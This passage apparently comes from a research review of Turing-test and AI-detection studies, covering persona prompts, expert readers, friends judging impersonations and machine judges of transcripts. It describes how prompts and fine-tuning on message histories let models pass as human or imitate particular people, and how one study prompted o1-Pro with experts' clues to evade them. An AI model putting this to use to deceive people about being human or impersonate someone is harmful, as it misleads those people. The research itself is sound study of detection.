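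These judges assumed that a machine would know only formal Finnish, but this model could write colloquial Finnish and had instructions to do so, while nobody had told the human participants to write casually. A judge who treated colloquial language as a sign of the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 cases where judges reached a decision. The judges' assumption would have been reasonable for a human impostor, since outsiders usually struggle with the way a group really talks, and language was the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games between people.

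The judges scored at chance partly because misleading clues offset useful ones. They were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, but right slightly more often than wrong when they relied on personal memories, tastes and feelings. They seemed to do better still when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, though they tried this with only 24 of 178 questions. Since the answers differed in noticeable ways, judges with a more accurate idea of what models can do might have scored well above chance on them.

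### Tests that the machines failed

The strongest result on the other side is from *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), a New Zealand study that followed Turing's 1950 description as closely as possible. Each interrogator sat in a separate room with a laptop for each witness, practised beforehand and took as long as they wanted. Nobody took part more than once. The researchers also ran the man-woman game to obtain the human error rate that Turing's criterion requires.

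Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. The machine therefore failed badly by Turing's criterion, which compares how often the machine and the men fool interrogators.

The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed elsewhere, but their own results give this little support. The median game against the machine lasted about 12 minutes, but game length had no significant effect on accuracy, and the interrogators were right in all four games that ended within five minutes. However, they made only one error in 37 games, so an effect of length would have been hard to detect. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are more informative, and there interrogators still chose the persona-prompted models more than half the time.

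The model and its prompt are a better explanation. The model was GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than any language model in the three-party tests described above. Temtsin and colleagues told it to answer "in formal language" in up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. They also told it to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Jones and Bergen's persona wrote in slang, and their software added the delays. Their interrogators identified GPT-4o 79% of the time when it had no persona. The two teams therefore agree that models of that generation fail without a good persona. The remaining difference, between 79% and 97%, could come from the formal style, the quieter setting or interrogators having only one game to concentrate on.

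The disagreement over the pass mark matters less than it seems. In the man-woman game, interrogators were wrong 57% of the time, not significantly different from guessing. If that figure also holds for American participants, Turing's criterion requires a win rate of roughly 57%. GPT-4.5 easily exceeded that in the five-minute games, and GPT-5 and LLaMa came close to it in the longer ones.

The machine also did poorly in two smaller tests. Restrepo Echavarría had interrogators question ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp for about seven minutes per session, and they identified it in nine of ten games. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports on an easy test and a harder one with the same model. In the easy test, people chatted with a single witness for two minutes. In the harder one, they had five minutes with a human and a machine side by side and had to pass a quiz on the instructions. The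 interrogator and the human witness both earned a bonus if the interrogator was right, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

With a persona prompt, 44% of people recognised the model in the easy test and 71% in the harder one. Without a persona, the figures were 68% and 93%. This is good evidence that conditions matter, but it doesn't show which ones, because the format, time and incentives all changed together. The witness in the easy test was always a machine, so its results can't show whether people detected anything or just answered "AI" more or less readily. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, also has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen tested.

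The paper makes some fair criticisms of Jones and Bergen. Their participants switched between interrogating and answering, received no bonus for correct verdicts and took no quiz. They also mistook ELIZA for a human in nearly a quarter of the five-minute games, which suggests that some weren't trying very hard. The obvious next test, which none of these studies ran, is a recent model with a good persona against interrogators who have money at stake and plenty of time.

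### How a machine can beat real people

If the test measured humanness directly, a machine that won 73% of its games would seem to be more human than humans, which makes no sense. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* treats such a result as a sign that the experiment was flawed.

Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits interrogators' expectations. If so, the result is less strange, because real people differ in how well they fit those expectations. Some are funny and chatty, while others answer in single words or sound oddly formal. If two real people competed as witnesses, one would win more often than the other without being any more human. In every game, a machine can play the sort of person who usually wins, while the human witnesses are whoever signed up.

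The persona helps GPT-4.5 pass as human. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched the model if asked to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be an easy experiment, but nobody has reported trying it. If human win rates rose to the model's level, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate would mostly reflect a well-chosen character. Otherwise, the model would be better than ordinary people at playing that character.

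Effort may matter too. The human witnesses took part for course credit or a small payment, and each had to be convincing in four separate rounds. Some may have become bored and tried less hard by the fourth, which wouldn't be a problem for a model.

Either way, interrogators noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people but misread it. With feedback, they might have learned to distrust the witness who seems most like a typical young internet user, just as a judge who knew what ChatGPT 5.2 could write would have distrusted colloquial Finnish. A result above 50% with ordinary people is therefore weak evidence about experienced judges, and may even indicate a difference that judges could learn to interpret correctly.

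### Does the prompt weaken the result?

Critics can reasonably ask whether the model or the person who wrote its instructions deserves credit for passing the test. Temtsin and colleagues compare the persona in the two-party studies with the chatbot Eugene Goostman, since both characters have an excuse for not knowing things. In an earlier prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it wasn't very knowledgeable and was bad at maths.

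Jones and Bergen answer that a model with no instructions would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model without a persona prompt, and it would be odd if that changed the verdict. They argue that superficial tricks such as slang and typing errors can stop a machine from failing but can't make it win, because in a three-party test it has to seem more human than a real person who can also use slang.

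That last argument is weaker than the others. Real people can use slang, but many don't, and the Finnish judges often picked the model because of its casual style.

Bergen gives a more useful account of what the prompt supplies. He says in UC San Diego's announcement that models "have the ability to appear human-like" but may be less able to work out how to do it. The bare prompt instructed GPT-4.5 to convince the interrogator, but the model still behaved too much like an assistant to do so reliably.

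The Finnish test suggests that this limitation has become less important. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona, which was young, casual, brief and a bit careless, much like the one Jones and Bergen had arrived at through several rounds of experiments. But its task was easier than the one GPT-4.5 faced with the bare prompt, because the researchers asked it to write instructions for a convincing imitator before any conversation began. GPT-4.5 might have managed that too if asked. By 2026 a good deal had also been published about which personas work, and ChatGPT 5.2 may have learned from it.

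A model that passes with even one prompt has shown that it can produce the behaviour, but a failure is weaker evidence about the model because the prompt may have been bad. So the New Zealand result doesn't cancel out Jones and Bergen's. However, the passes only show that models can pass as a casual young adult who isn't expected to know much. A persona that has to be a competent nurse or a particular colleague gives the interrogator much more to check, and excuses like "i'm bad at maths lol" won't work for long.

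### The rate of change

Converting the results to d′ puts the two-party and three-party tests on a single scale, where negative values mean that interrogators preferred the machine.

| Published | Machine and prompt | Test | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Several models, personas | Two-party, 2 minutes | 0.9 |
| 2024 | GPT-4, persona | Two-party, 5 minutes | 0.3 |
| 2025 | GPT-4-Turbo, formal style | Three-party, no limit | 2.7 |
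| 2025 | GPT-4o, bare | Three-party, 5 minutes | 1.1 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, bare | Three-party, 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, persona | Three-party, 5 minutes | −0.9 |
| 2026 | GPT-5, persona | Three-party, 15 minutes | −0.3 |
| 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2, own persona | Three-party in Finnish, no limit | 0.05 |

The interrogators, the format and the prompts changed along with the models between the first row and the sixth, so the difference between those rows doesn't measure the speed of progress. Even results from the same year differ by more than three and a half units, mostly because of how the researchers set up the machine.

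The best comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt, because the same groups of interrogators judged both in the same weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about nine months after GPT-4o, and d′ fell by half. Even this comparison is a poor basis for a yearly rate, because LLaMa-3.1-405B, released in July 2024, did as well with the bare prompt as GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

The studies do support the rougher claim that, for casual interrogators in short English conversations, machines closed the gap with real people in about two years. In 2023, GPT-4 with its best prompt was still well short of real people in five-minute chats. By early 2025, two models could match or beat real people in a harder format, and one of them had been available since the previous summer.

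Progress since then is much less clear. Ordinary interrogators were already at chance or worse in early 2025, so their verdicts can hardly reflect further improvement in the models. The tests also lag behind the models. The newest model named in any of these studies is ChatGPT 5.2, and there appears to be no published live test of a model released in 2026.

A standing test would help in judging the pace. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, built an online platform where people and language models meet in groups of four, chat for three minutes and then all say who they think is human. People can return whenever they like, so the organisers could follow both the models and the judges over time. In the first trial, which had only 17 people and 19 models, the humans were still recognisable to some extent, though participants made mistakes that the researchers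 had not expected.

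## Tests in which the judges are experts or insiders

By early 2025, ordinary interrogators could no longer pick out the best-prompted models in short chats. Experts and insiders have done better in most of the tests that include them, though their margins varied widely. A panel of practised editors missed one machine-written article in 150, while close friends only sometimes spotted a machine imitating someone they knew. The tests are few and mostly small, and most used models from 2024 or earlier, so they mainly show how experts were doing about two years ago.

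### Knowledge of AI

Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy in the five-minute games, nor did either predict it in the 15-minute games. Jones and Bergen concluded that the ability to spot a machine is spread fairly evenly across the population, which would mean that expertise in AI makes little difference.

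A study of readers suggests the opposite. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. Half the articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model had written the other half from matching titles and subtitles.

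Five people read the first 60 articles. Four of them either never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. On average, these four caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing, yet they rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5. The fifth reader edited AI-generated text every day and made hardly any mistakes. The researchers then found four more people with a similar background. On the same articles, these five experts caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. The d′ is about 0.1 for the non-experts and 3.3 for the experts.

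The experts then judged 240 new articles under harder conditions. Russell and colleagues switched to a different company's model, then paraphrased the machine's text sentence by sentence, then switched to o1-Pro, which OpenAI released during the study. For the last batch, they asked each expert to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who used it. The experts' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that batch, and it was wrong on only one of the 300 articles overall.

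A single expert is less reliable than the panel. Individually, the five averaged about 91% over the 300 articles. One of them caught at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro and none of the ones it wrote with the guidebook. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. The Finnish judges made the same mistake about colloquial Finnish.

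The panel could outvote a member's bad rule of thumb because its members looked for different things. One noticed the names, since well over half of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone named Emily or Sarah. Another checked whether the quotations sounded like speech, and a third checked whether the details seemed to have any purpose. An interrogator in a Turing test judges alone, with no colleagues to correct this kind of mistake.

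### Why experience counted in one study and not in the other

Russell and colleagues' experts did well partly because of how they were chosen. The ten candidates all edited AI text, used language models often and worked as writers or editors. Each took a short test of five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five candidates got at least four right, and four of those five reached 90% on the full set of 60. So fewer than half of the candidates reached 90%, even though all of them had the right background. One of the four non-experts also used language models daily, in a finance and operations job.

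A questionnaire about chatbot use would have put that non-expert and the six candidates who failed in the same category as the best readers. So it isn't surprising that self-reported use didn't predict who judged well in Jones and Bergen's games. Their result shows that being familiar with chatbots doesn't make someone a good judge, but good judges may still exist.

Choosing the experts by their scores on 60 articles inflates their results on those articles, but it can't explain how well they did on the other 240, which they had never seen.

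The two tasks also differ greatly. The articles averaged 600 to 800 words, in the polished style that models produce by default. In the five-minute games, a typical witness sent about four short messages, and the most successful models wrote in slang. The expert readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. A persona prompt disguises both, and a message like "lol same" has very little of either. The readers could also take their time, at 8 to 12 articles an hour, while an interrogator has to think up questions and keep two conversations going.

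A live interrogator has one advantage over a reader, the choice of what to ask. Nonsense messages and jailbreaks worked best in Jones and Bergen's games, and an AI researcher would presumably be better at both.

A little evidence suggests that experience helps in live chat too. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had people chat with either someone they knew or a machine imitating that person. Experience with AI was one of only two traits of the judges that predicted whether they would spot the machine. But standard tricks for exposing a chatbot worked badly, which Shi and colleagues attributed to participants using old or widely known ones. Developers train their models to resist known tricks, so AI experts may need to keep updating their methods to keep their advantage in conversation. Someone who could expose GPT-4 in 2023 may not be able to expose a current model.

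Practice with feedback might also build skill, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Shi and colleagues told participants the truth after every conversation, and accuracy did not improve from one round to the next. Participants had only about nine conversations each, with a different mix of systems, which is probably too little to learn much from. The expert readers received no feedback during the study. They had learned from months or years of correcting AI prose for a living.

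None of these tests used AI researchers as live interrogators. Zhang and colleagues had 33 AI experts judge transcripts, so the experts couldn't ask questions.

### Subject specialists

The best-known test with scholars used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Participants then had to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

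The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of five 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Because choosing among five answers is harder than choosing between two, the same ability, a d′ of about 1, would have given 77% accuracy if the experts had compared Dennett's answer with a single machine answer.

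Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the Dennett experts, while ordinary participants scored close to chance. Apparently, being used to reading philosophy helped, and detailed knowledge of Dennett added little. This may be because the answers were too short for experts to make much use of that knowledge. An expert who could have replied "but you argued the opposite in 1991" would have been much more likely to identify the model's answers, particularly with GPT-3, which was poor at defending a position over several turns.

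Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a recent model and live questioning, in philosophy or any other academic subject. The closest thing is work with programmers at the University of Helsinki. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila, 2025) illustrates it with one exchange, in which a professional programmer asked two witnesses, a model and a human, what they do when they get stuck. The model gave a tidy sequence of steps, from reading the error messages to asking colleagues. The human said it depended on the problem, and that when really stuck they would ask a particular colleague who was likely to know.

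The judge correctly picked the human, reasoning that programming problems vary, so a straightforward answer was suspicious, and that the model's answer read like a list. Segersven and Mannila present the exchange as an example of a judge using programming experience. That is fair for the first reason, but the second requires no knowledge of programming, and a better prompt would have stopped the model from writing in that style. It is therefore unclear how much the judge's profession helped.

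A specialist would also have to decide what counts as suspicious. Looking for errors made sense with GPT-3. With a current model, a doctor questioning a supposed junior nurse might do better to look for answers that are too complete, since judges in Jones and Bergen's games often reached the right verdict by noticing something that the human did not know.

### Members of a community

Sociologists used the imitation game long before language models could play it. In their version, a member of a group questions another member and an outsider pretending to belong, and tries to tell them apart. A Scot might question another Scot and an English person. The method grew out of work by the British sociologist of science Harry Collins on what he calls interactional expertise.

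Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialism without the ability to practise it. People acquire it by talking at length with practitioners. A sociologist who has spent years among physicists may discuss the noise in a detector as they do without knowing how to repair one. Someone who can do the work has contributory expertise. Collins regards interactional expertise as a real and demanding kind of knowledge, because much of what practitioners know is tacit and an outsider can pick it up only by taking part in their conversations.

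In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006), colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges with normal vision mostly could not pick them out. People with normal vision did much worse when they pretended to be colour-blind. The colour-blind players could pass without ever having seen colours normally because they had listened to others talk about colour all their lives, while hardly anyone else has spent much time listening to colour-blind people talk about their vision.

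A language model is an extreme case of knowing a community's language without taking part in its activities. If exposure to enough talk is all it takes to pass as a member, a model should be able to pass in any community that writes a lot. Segersven and Arminen (2025) tested this in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, a pilot study with rock climbers and ChatGPT-4. The climbers could ask anything they thought would distinguish the machine from a fellow climber.

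The model talked convincingly about climbing slang and facts, but not about bodily and emotional experience, such as fear or the discipline of training. A judge might therefore learn much more by asking what it is like to take a "whipper" (a long fall onto the rope) than by asking what the word means.

There are two possible explanations for this, and they imply different rates of progress. Perhaps talking about fear on a rock face requires having a body that has been afraid, in which case more training text won't help. Or perhaps climbers write much more about routes and equipment than about how they manage fear, in which case the model lacked examples, and better data or a better prompt would close the gap. The colour-blindness experiment favours the second explanation, because it shows people talking convincingly about an experience they have never had. However, those people learned in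 conversation, where others could correct them, while a model learns mostly from written text.

In 14 of the 178 question rounds in the Finnish test, judges relied on signs of physical presence and sensory experience. With ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine, they were wrong as often as they were right. This fits the idea that the gap has narrowed since ChatGPT-4, but 14 rounds are very few, and the judges were Finns asking about daily life rather than climbers asking about climbing.

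Segersven and Henttonen point out that the outcome depends on the judges as much as on the imitator. A judge succeeds when their ability to think of distinguishing questions exceeds the imitator's fluency, and the best questions come from groups that are active and have their own language. Climbers, for example, climb together and talk about it constantly. People who live in Finland are a much looser group, so they may have fewer questions that only an insider could answer.

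A still weaker shared background can also appear to help. The students in Jones and Bergen's study scored between 0.3 and 0.8 higher in d′ than the paid online participants, depending on the machine. But they scored about 0.4 higher even against ELIZA, which an attentive person can expose without knowing anything about the campus, so some of their advantage was probably due to effort or general skill. Despite this advantage, they usually picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human over their fellow students.

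### People who know the person

Friends and relatives should be the hardest judges of all to fool. Three studies have tested this.

*IMPersona* is the largest of these tests. Shi and colleagues built machine versions of 12 people and had 114 of those people's acquaintances hold just over 1,000 three-minute conversations, each with either the real person or a machine version. The conversations started from a set topic, either general ("Do pineapples belong on pizza?") or personal, such as a favourite holiday. Some systems were large commercial models with a sample of the person's messages in the prompt. Others were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the person's message history. Most systems also had a "memory" that looked up facts from old conversations.

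| System | Judged to be the real person | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt and memory | 5% | 2.1 |
| o1, prompt and memory | 13% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt and memory | 25% | 1.2 |
| Small Llama, 500 messages, memory | 25% | 1.2 |
| Small Llama, 4,000 messages, memory | 35% | 0.9 |
| Small Llama, full history, no memory | 42% | 0.7 |
| Small Llama, full history, memory | 44% | 0.7 |
| The real person | 71% | 0 |

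The best machine still fell well short of the real person. A d′ of 0.7 would mean that acquaintances comparing the two side by side picked the real person about 68% of the time. But that is a small margin for judges who knew the person, and many of the judges were computer science students with experience of AI.

The commercial models were far more capable in general, but they did worst because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic. A much smaller model did better once it had learned from enough of the person's messages, and fine-tuning it cost less than $5 in computing. The gap between the systems and a friend therefore depended mainly on personal data and how the researchers used it. Progress in general models could leave that gap almost unchanged for years, and then someone with access to a phone's message history could reduce it by two thirds in an afternoon.

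How often the judges texted with the person significantly predicted their accuracy, but how close they were to the person did not. Even siblings and good friends struggled if they rarely exchanged messages with the person, which makes sense because people can know someone well without knowing how they text.

Judges consistently identified the machine by asking about the present, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment. Shi and colleagues call this a lasting weakness, because a model has no information from after its training ends. Their claim is too strong for news and weather, which a model with web access can look up, but it holds better for questions like "are you still at Dan's?", whose answers aren't on any website.

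#### Strangers and friends prefer different machines

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared friends with strangers as judges. A volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions. Five systems, all based on a small open model, answered the same questions. Seven friends of at least three years and five strangers, who had read only a short profile of the volunteer, then ranked the six answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

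The friends ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any machine's. The strangers didn't, and they significantly preferred one system's answers to the volunteer's own. That system could look up old messages but had not been fine-tuned on the volunteer's style. Systems of this type did worst with the friends.

A question about big cities and small ones shows why. The volunteer chose big cities straight away and gave a short reason. The strangers' favourite system leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy the quiet of a small town. A friend would know that the volunteer doesn't talk like that, but a stranger would have no reason to find it odd.

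A change that makes a machine more convincing to strangers can make it less convincing to friends. This is the clearest evidence against treating progress with ordinary interrogators as an early stage of progress with experts. The evidence comes from one volunteer, twelve judges and written answers without conversation, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction is unlikely to be peculiar to this volunteer.

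#### The Personal Imitation Game

Unlike the studies above, the Personal Imitation Game pits a live human impersonator against the machine. It also lets the judge chat with two witnesses at once. Wellyanto and colleagues first ran 30 rounds with groups of three friends and no machine, in which one friend tried to pass as another. The judges identified the right person in 17 rounds, or 57%. People are evidently bad at spotting an impersonator even among close friends, at least when the rules forbid personal questions.

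The researchers then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, without fine-tuning. Before each reply, the software searched an archive of 434,085 messages the author had sent or received between 2013 and 2024, and gave the model the 50 most relevant passages. The model also had his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

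Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues served as judges. They had known him for six and a half years on average, and each had up to ten minutes with him and the system in the same chat room. Thirteen of the 20 chose the author. In ten other rounds, the judge chose between the system and a friend trying to imitate him, and picked the system in seven.

These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Thirteen correct out of 20 is compatible with an accuracy between 43% and 82%, or a d′ between about −0.2 and 1.3. If the true accuracy is 65%, a test would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing. Turing's own criterion compares the machine with human impersonators. They fooled the judge in 43% of rounds and the machine did so in 35%, a difference that could easily be luck. Still, 65% is close to the 68% that the *IMPersona* results imply for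 two witnesses, even though the two studies used quite different methods.

The conditions mostly favoured the machine. Nobody had told the judges that an AI might be present, and the author had to hold two conversations at once, which probably made it harder for him to sound like himself.

The system's mistakes were mostly exaggerations. It used the author's favourite emojis too often and opened three messages with "Yo bruh". One friend noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. Another called the witness incompetent and got no reaction, although the real author would have pushed back. One judge chose correctly after recognising a mention of New Orleans, where the judge and the author had been to a bachelor party together. The system had access to that exchange too but didn't use it.

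A newer model would probably avoid the repetition, a general weakness of older models. The missed reference to New Orleans is harder to fix, because the system has to pick out which of several hundred thousand messages matters to this friend at this moment. But getting access to the messages is becoming easier. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages. Anyone who gained control of such a set-up could search the owner's messages much as this system searched the author's.

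### Experts who were not expecting a machine

The most widely reported cases of fooled experts involve people who weren't looking for a machine. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 under the names of invented students in five psychology modules at a British university. The markers, who did not know about the test, flagged only 6% of these answers and on average gave them higher grades than real students' answers.

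Professional editors have done no better. In August 2025, Press Gazette reported that *Wired*, Business Insider and other outlets had published and later taken down articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard that appeared to be AI-generated.

In such cases, a marker who expects nearly every script to come from a student will need very strong evidence before accusing anybody, and so will miss most machine-written scripts even if they are good at recognising them. Suppose a marker has a d′ of 2, which would give 92% accuracy in a three-party test, and believes that one script in a hundred is machine-written. To make the fewest mistakes overall, this marker should flag only the most blatant cases, which would catch about 10% of the machine-written scripts. A detection rate of 6% therefore doesn't show that experts can no longer tell, because it is compatible with considerable skill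 as well as with none.

Real markers have other reasons not to report a script as AI-written. A false accusation seriously harms a student. Marking schemes reward correct answers, so markers look for those and have little time for anything else. They also can't question the author. An interrogator in a three-party test has none of these problems. A wrong verdict harms nobody, and the interrogator can question both witnesses, knowing that exactly one is a machine.

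The Personal Imitation Game shows how much expectation matters even among close friends. The judges knew that one witness was an impersonator but assumed it was a person, so they spent ten minutes studying the witness's messages, down to the emoji, for signs of a human impersonator. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

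Margaux Blanchard's career ended when one editor became suspicious. Jacob Furedi, who was launching a magazine called Dispatch, received a pitch about a former mining town in Colorado named Gravemont. He looked for the town and found no evidence that it existed. The pitch was well written, and anyone could have discovered the problem by looking up the town, but only someone on guard would have bothered.

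Cases like these are good evidence about fraud, where the victim is rarely on guard, but very weak evidence of how close machines are to fooling experts who are trying to catch them.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a live test in which proven experts question a recent model at length and are paid for correct verdicts. In May 2026, Jones and Bergen were still suggesting that future studies try expert interrogators, payment for accuracy, practice with feedback and sessions of an hour or more.

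Existing studies have some of the features of a good test with expert judges. Temtsin and colleagues gave interrogators as much time as they wanted, but recruited ordinary people and used a badly prompted model. The climbers could ask whatever they liked, but theirs was a small pilot with a model from 2023. Wellyanto and colleagues paid for correct verdicts when all the players were human, but paid a flat $10 for the rounds with the machine. Russell and colleagues used judges of proven skill, but the judges couldn't ask questions.

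Cost doesn't justify the gap. Russell and colleagues spent about $865 on each expert for all 300 articles, so an ordinary research grant would easily cover a live test with ten experts, even at several times that rate. Choosing the experts is harder. Many experienced editors failed the screening test, which suggests that job titles and questionnaires aren't enough to identify good judges. Candidates would first have to pass a test on an older model.

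If ten such experts played 20 games each and caught the machine in 190 of the 200, their accuracy would be 95%, give or take about three points, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.3. This result would show how far the machine was from fooling them. The same experts could repeat the test a year later with a newer model, and with the older one to check whether their own skill had changed. Comparing the two tests would provide the first direct measurement of how quickly the gap is shrinking.

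## Judges who read transcripts: people compared with machines

Live tests with experts are rare, but in several large studies the judges only read transcripts. These studies can't show how well a model would fool an expert who could question it. Their advantage is that every judge sees the same text, so researchers can compare how well people, language models and statistical programs use it to tell humans from AI.

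Comparing people with machines matters because a judge can fail for two different reasons. Suppose a chatbot writes exactly as people do, except that it uses twice as many commas. Readers who ignore commas will do no better than guessing, while a program that counts them will nearly always be right. If the developers then reduce the commas to the human level, the program will fail too. Zhao and colleagues call the first case a failure of readout, because the text carries a trace of its source and the judge misses it. They call the second a failure of encoding, because the text carries no such trace. Only in the second case is the machine's text equivalent to human text, so that no expert could beat chance by reading it.

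Either failure could produce a win rate near 50%. To tell them apart, we need a second judge that is better than people at finding traces.

### Answers to short stories

Zhao and colleagues had people read a short story, such as one involving a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two answers to a question about what a character was thinking or doing. A person had written one answer and a language model the other. Some judges had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. The researchers used only correct answers, so judges couldn't identify the AI by mistakes about the story.

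In all, 3,824 people gave one verdict each, about half on answers by GPT-4 and half on answers by GPT-5. Each model also judged the answers written by its own generation. The table gives the d′ of each judge.

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, picking the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, picking the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model itself, picking the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
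| The model itself, picking the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

These d′ values are not on the scale used for the live tests, because they leave out the √2 correction for comparing two witnesses. The researchers also calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only eight verdicts, so even a flawless judge scores about 2.6. GPT-5's score of 2 is therefore close to the maximum and corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 90%. People's accuracy, averaged over the two tasks, fell from about 75% to about 61%.

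To measure how strong the traces in the text were, the researchers trained a simple classifier, a statistical program that learns from labelled examples. It used 12 features, such as length, punctuation, typing errors and needless repetition. Its accuracy was 98% with GPT-4's answers and 93% with GPT-5's. The traces had therefore become somewhat fainter, but most of the information was still there, and people had difficulty with GPT-5 mostly because they failed to use it.

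The researchers also checked which clues each judge relied on by comparing the weight the judge gave each feature with its weight in the classifier. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. People's scores fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when looking for the AI's answer and from 0.70 to 0.35 when looking for the human's. GPT-5 scored 0.92 on both tasks.

As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was asked to identify the AI's or the human's. Because GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, this tendency helped it identify the AI's answer but put it well below chance at identifying the human's.

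GPT-5 judged transcripts well, but its explanations didn't match its choices. It listed detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but in practice it treated all three as signs of a human. Someone who tried to learn the skill from its explanations would therefore learn to read several clues backwards. People's explanations matched their choices much better.

### How fast the gap closed, and for whom

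OpenAI released GPT-5 nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. In that time, people's margin over guessing fell by more than half, from about 25 percentage points to 11. The classifier's margin fell by only about an eighth, from 48 points to 43. The gap is therefore closing quickly when human readers are the judges, but slowly when the judge is the classifier, the best one available.

Accuracy understates the change in the text, because it barely moves when a judge is nearly perfect. The classifier's error rate rose more than fourfold, from 1.7% to 7.5%. With the √2 correction, its d′ fell from about 3.0 to 2.0, while people's fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. So the text became much more like human writing, and the classifier still does well mainly because it started so far above chance. Two more drops in d′ of that size would bring it down to chance. But the size of the drop is very uncertain.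 With about 120 pairs of answers per model, the true drop in accuracy could be anything from 0.4 to 11 points.

A better classifier might also exceed 93% by using traces that the 12 features don't capture. But nobody had told GPT-5 to sound human, and an instruction to punctuate less and make a few typing errors might have removed much of what the classifier was using.

The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges show the opposite trend from the results for people. GPT-4 could not reliably pick out its own answers, but GPT-5 could. Measured by the newest model's ability to recognise its own writing, the gap grew between 2023 and 2025, even though the writing became more human. However, a judge may find its own style easier to recognise, so GPT-5 might do worse with answers from another company's model.

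All of this concerns single paragraphs about set stories. Nobody chatted with the models, and a judge who suspected an answer couldn't ask about it.

### Machine judges and persona prompts

Machine judges find it much harder to identify an AI that has been given a persona prompt. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations in *Inverse Turing Bench*. They gave machine judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which witness was the human. The judges had to rely on the questions the original interrogators had asked. The table gives the machine judges' accuracy and that of the live interrogators in the same games.

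| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Live interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

When the machines had no persona, the two language-model judges identified nearly all of them. When the machines were given one, the judges lost most of their advantage over guessing, though they still did much better than the people who had asked the questions. The models seem to have relied on roughly the same cues as people, such as tone and the coherence of the conversation, which a persona disguises.

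GPTZero is a commercial detector that uses the probability a language model assigns to each successive word. Hager and colleagues found that its accuracy held up when the machines adopted personas. So even the conversations in which people preferred the machine to the human contained traces that a program could find most of the time. The interrogators in those games missed evidence that was in the text, as happened with the short stories.

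Some of GPTZero's success may come from timing. The witnesses were models from 2024 and early 2025, while the best judges were newer and may have been trained on those models' output. Timing may also explain some of the improvement among language models as judges. On the same transcripts, GPT-3.5 scored 40%, GPT-4 48%, GPT-5.1 up to 68% and GPT-5.5 up to 76%. A fair measure of the current gap would need transcripts from a model as new as the judge.

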